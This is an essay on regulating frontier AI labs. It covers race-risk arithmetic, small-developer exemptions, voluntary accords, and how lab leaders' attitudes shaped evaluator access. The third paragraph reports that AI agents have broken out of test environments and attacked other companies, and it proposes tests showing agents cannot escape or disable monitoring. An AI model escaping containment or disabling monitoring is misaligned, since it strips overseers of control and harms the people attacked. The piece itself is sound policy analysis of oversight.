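AI leaders most often object that limits would hand the lead to less careful developers. Whether that would increase the overall risk depends on how much safer the limits make the labs they cover. Suppose labs in countries with strict rules have a 90% chance of building the decisive AI first, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, and developers elsewhere have a 10% chance, with a 30% risk. The overall risk is 21%. If new rules halve the risk at the regulated labs, the overall risk falls unless the other developers' chance of coming first rises above 55%. If the rules only cut the risk at the regulated labs from 20% to 18%, the overall risk increases once that chance passes 25%. The objection is therefore much stronger against rules that slow labs down without making them much safer.

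Congress can limit the advantage that regulation gives established companies by exempting small developers, and the June draft applied its strictest duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A voluntary system may also entrench established companies. Under the White House accord, participating companies will meet regularly to agree on safety standards, and a start-up outside the group might later have to meet standards that its competitors wrote.

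A regulator could begin with conduct that it can observe, since agents have already broken out of test environments and attacked other companies. It could require a lab to show that its agents cannot escape or disable monitoring before the lab trains a stronger model. Some critics object that catastrophic risks are too speculative to regulate, and they are right that no official can calculate the probability of extinction from a new model, but this requirement would not depend on that figure. A lab could still pass such a test and face dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

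Another objection is that focusing on Altman's or Amodei's character distracts from the pressures anyone in their place would face. The race experiment partly supports this objection. Leaders also change their minds or leave, so a rule is poor if it works only under a cautious chief executive.

Leaders' attitudes matter wherever rules leave them a choice, and current rules leave them many. They can influence the limit in a safety framework, the choice of auditor and the documents an evaluator may read. At both Meta and xAI, the leader alone can also replace directors who might object. Altman and Amodei made much the same promise about evaluators on the same day, but two months later their companies offered very different access. Their attitudes to scrutiny may explain the difference. Legal caution may also explain it, because California had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in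 October, and OpenAI's lawyers had reason to worry about what evaluators might publish. A law that fixed the terms of access would have given evaluators the same rights at both companies, whatever the reason for the difference.
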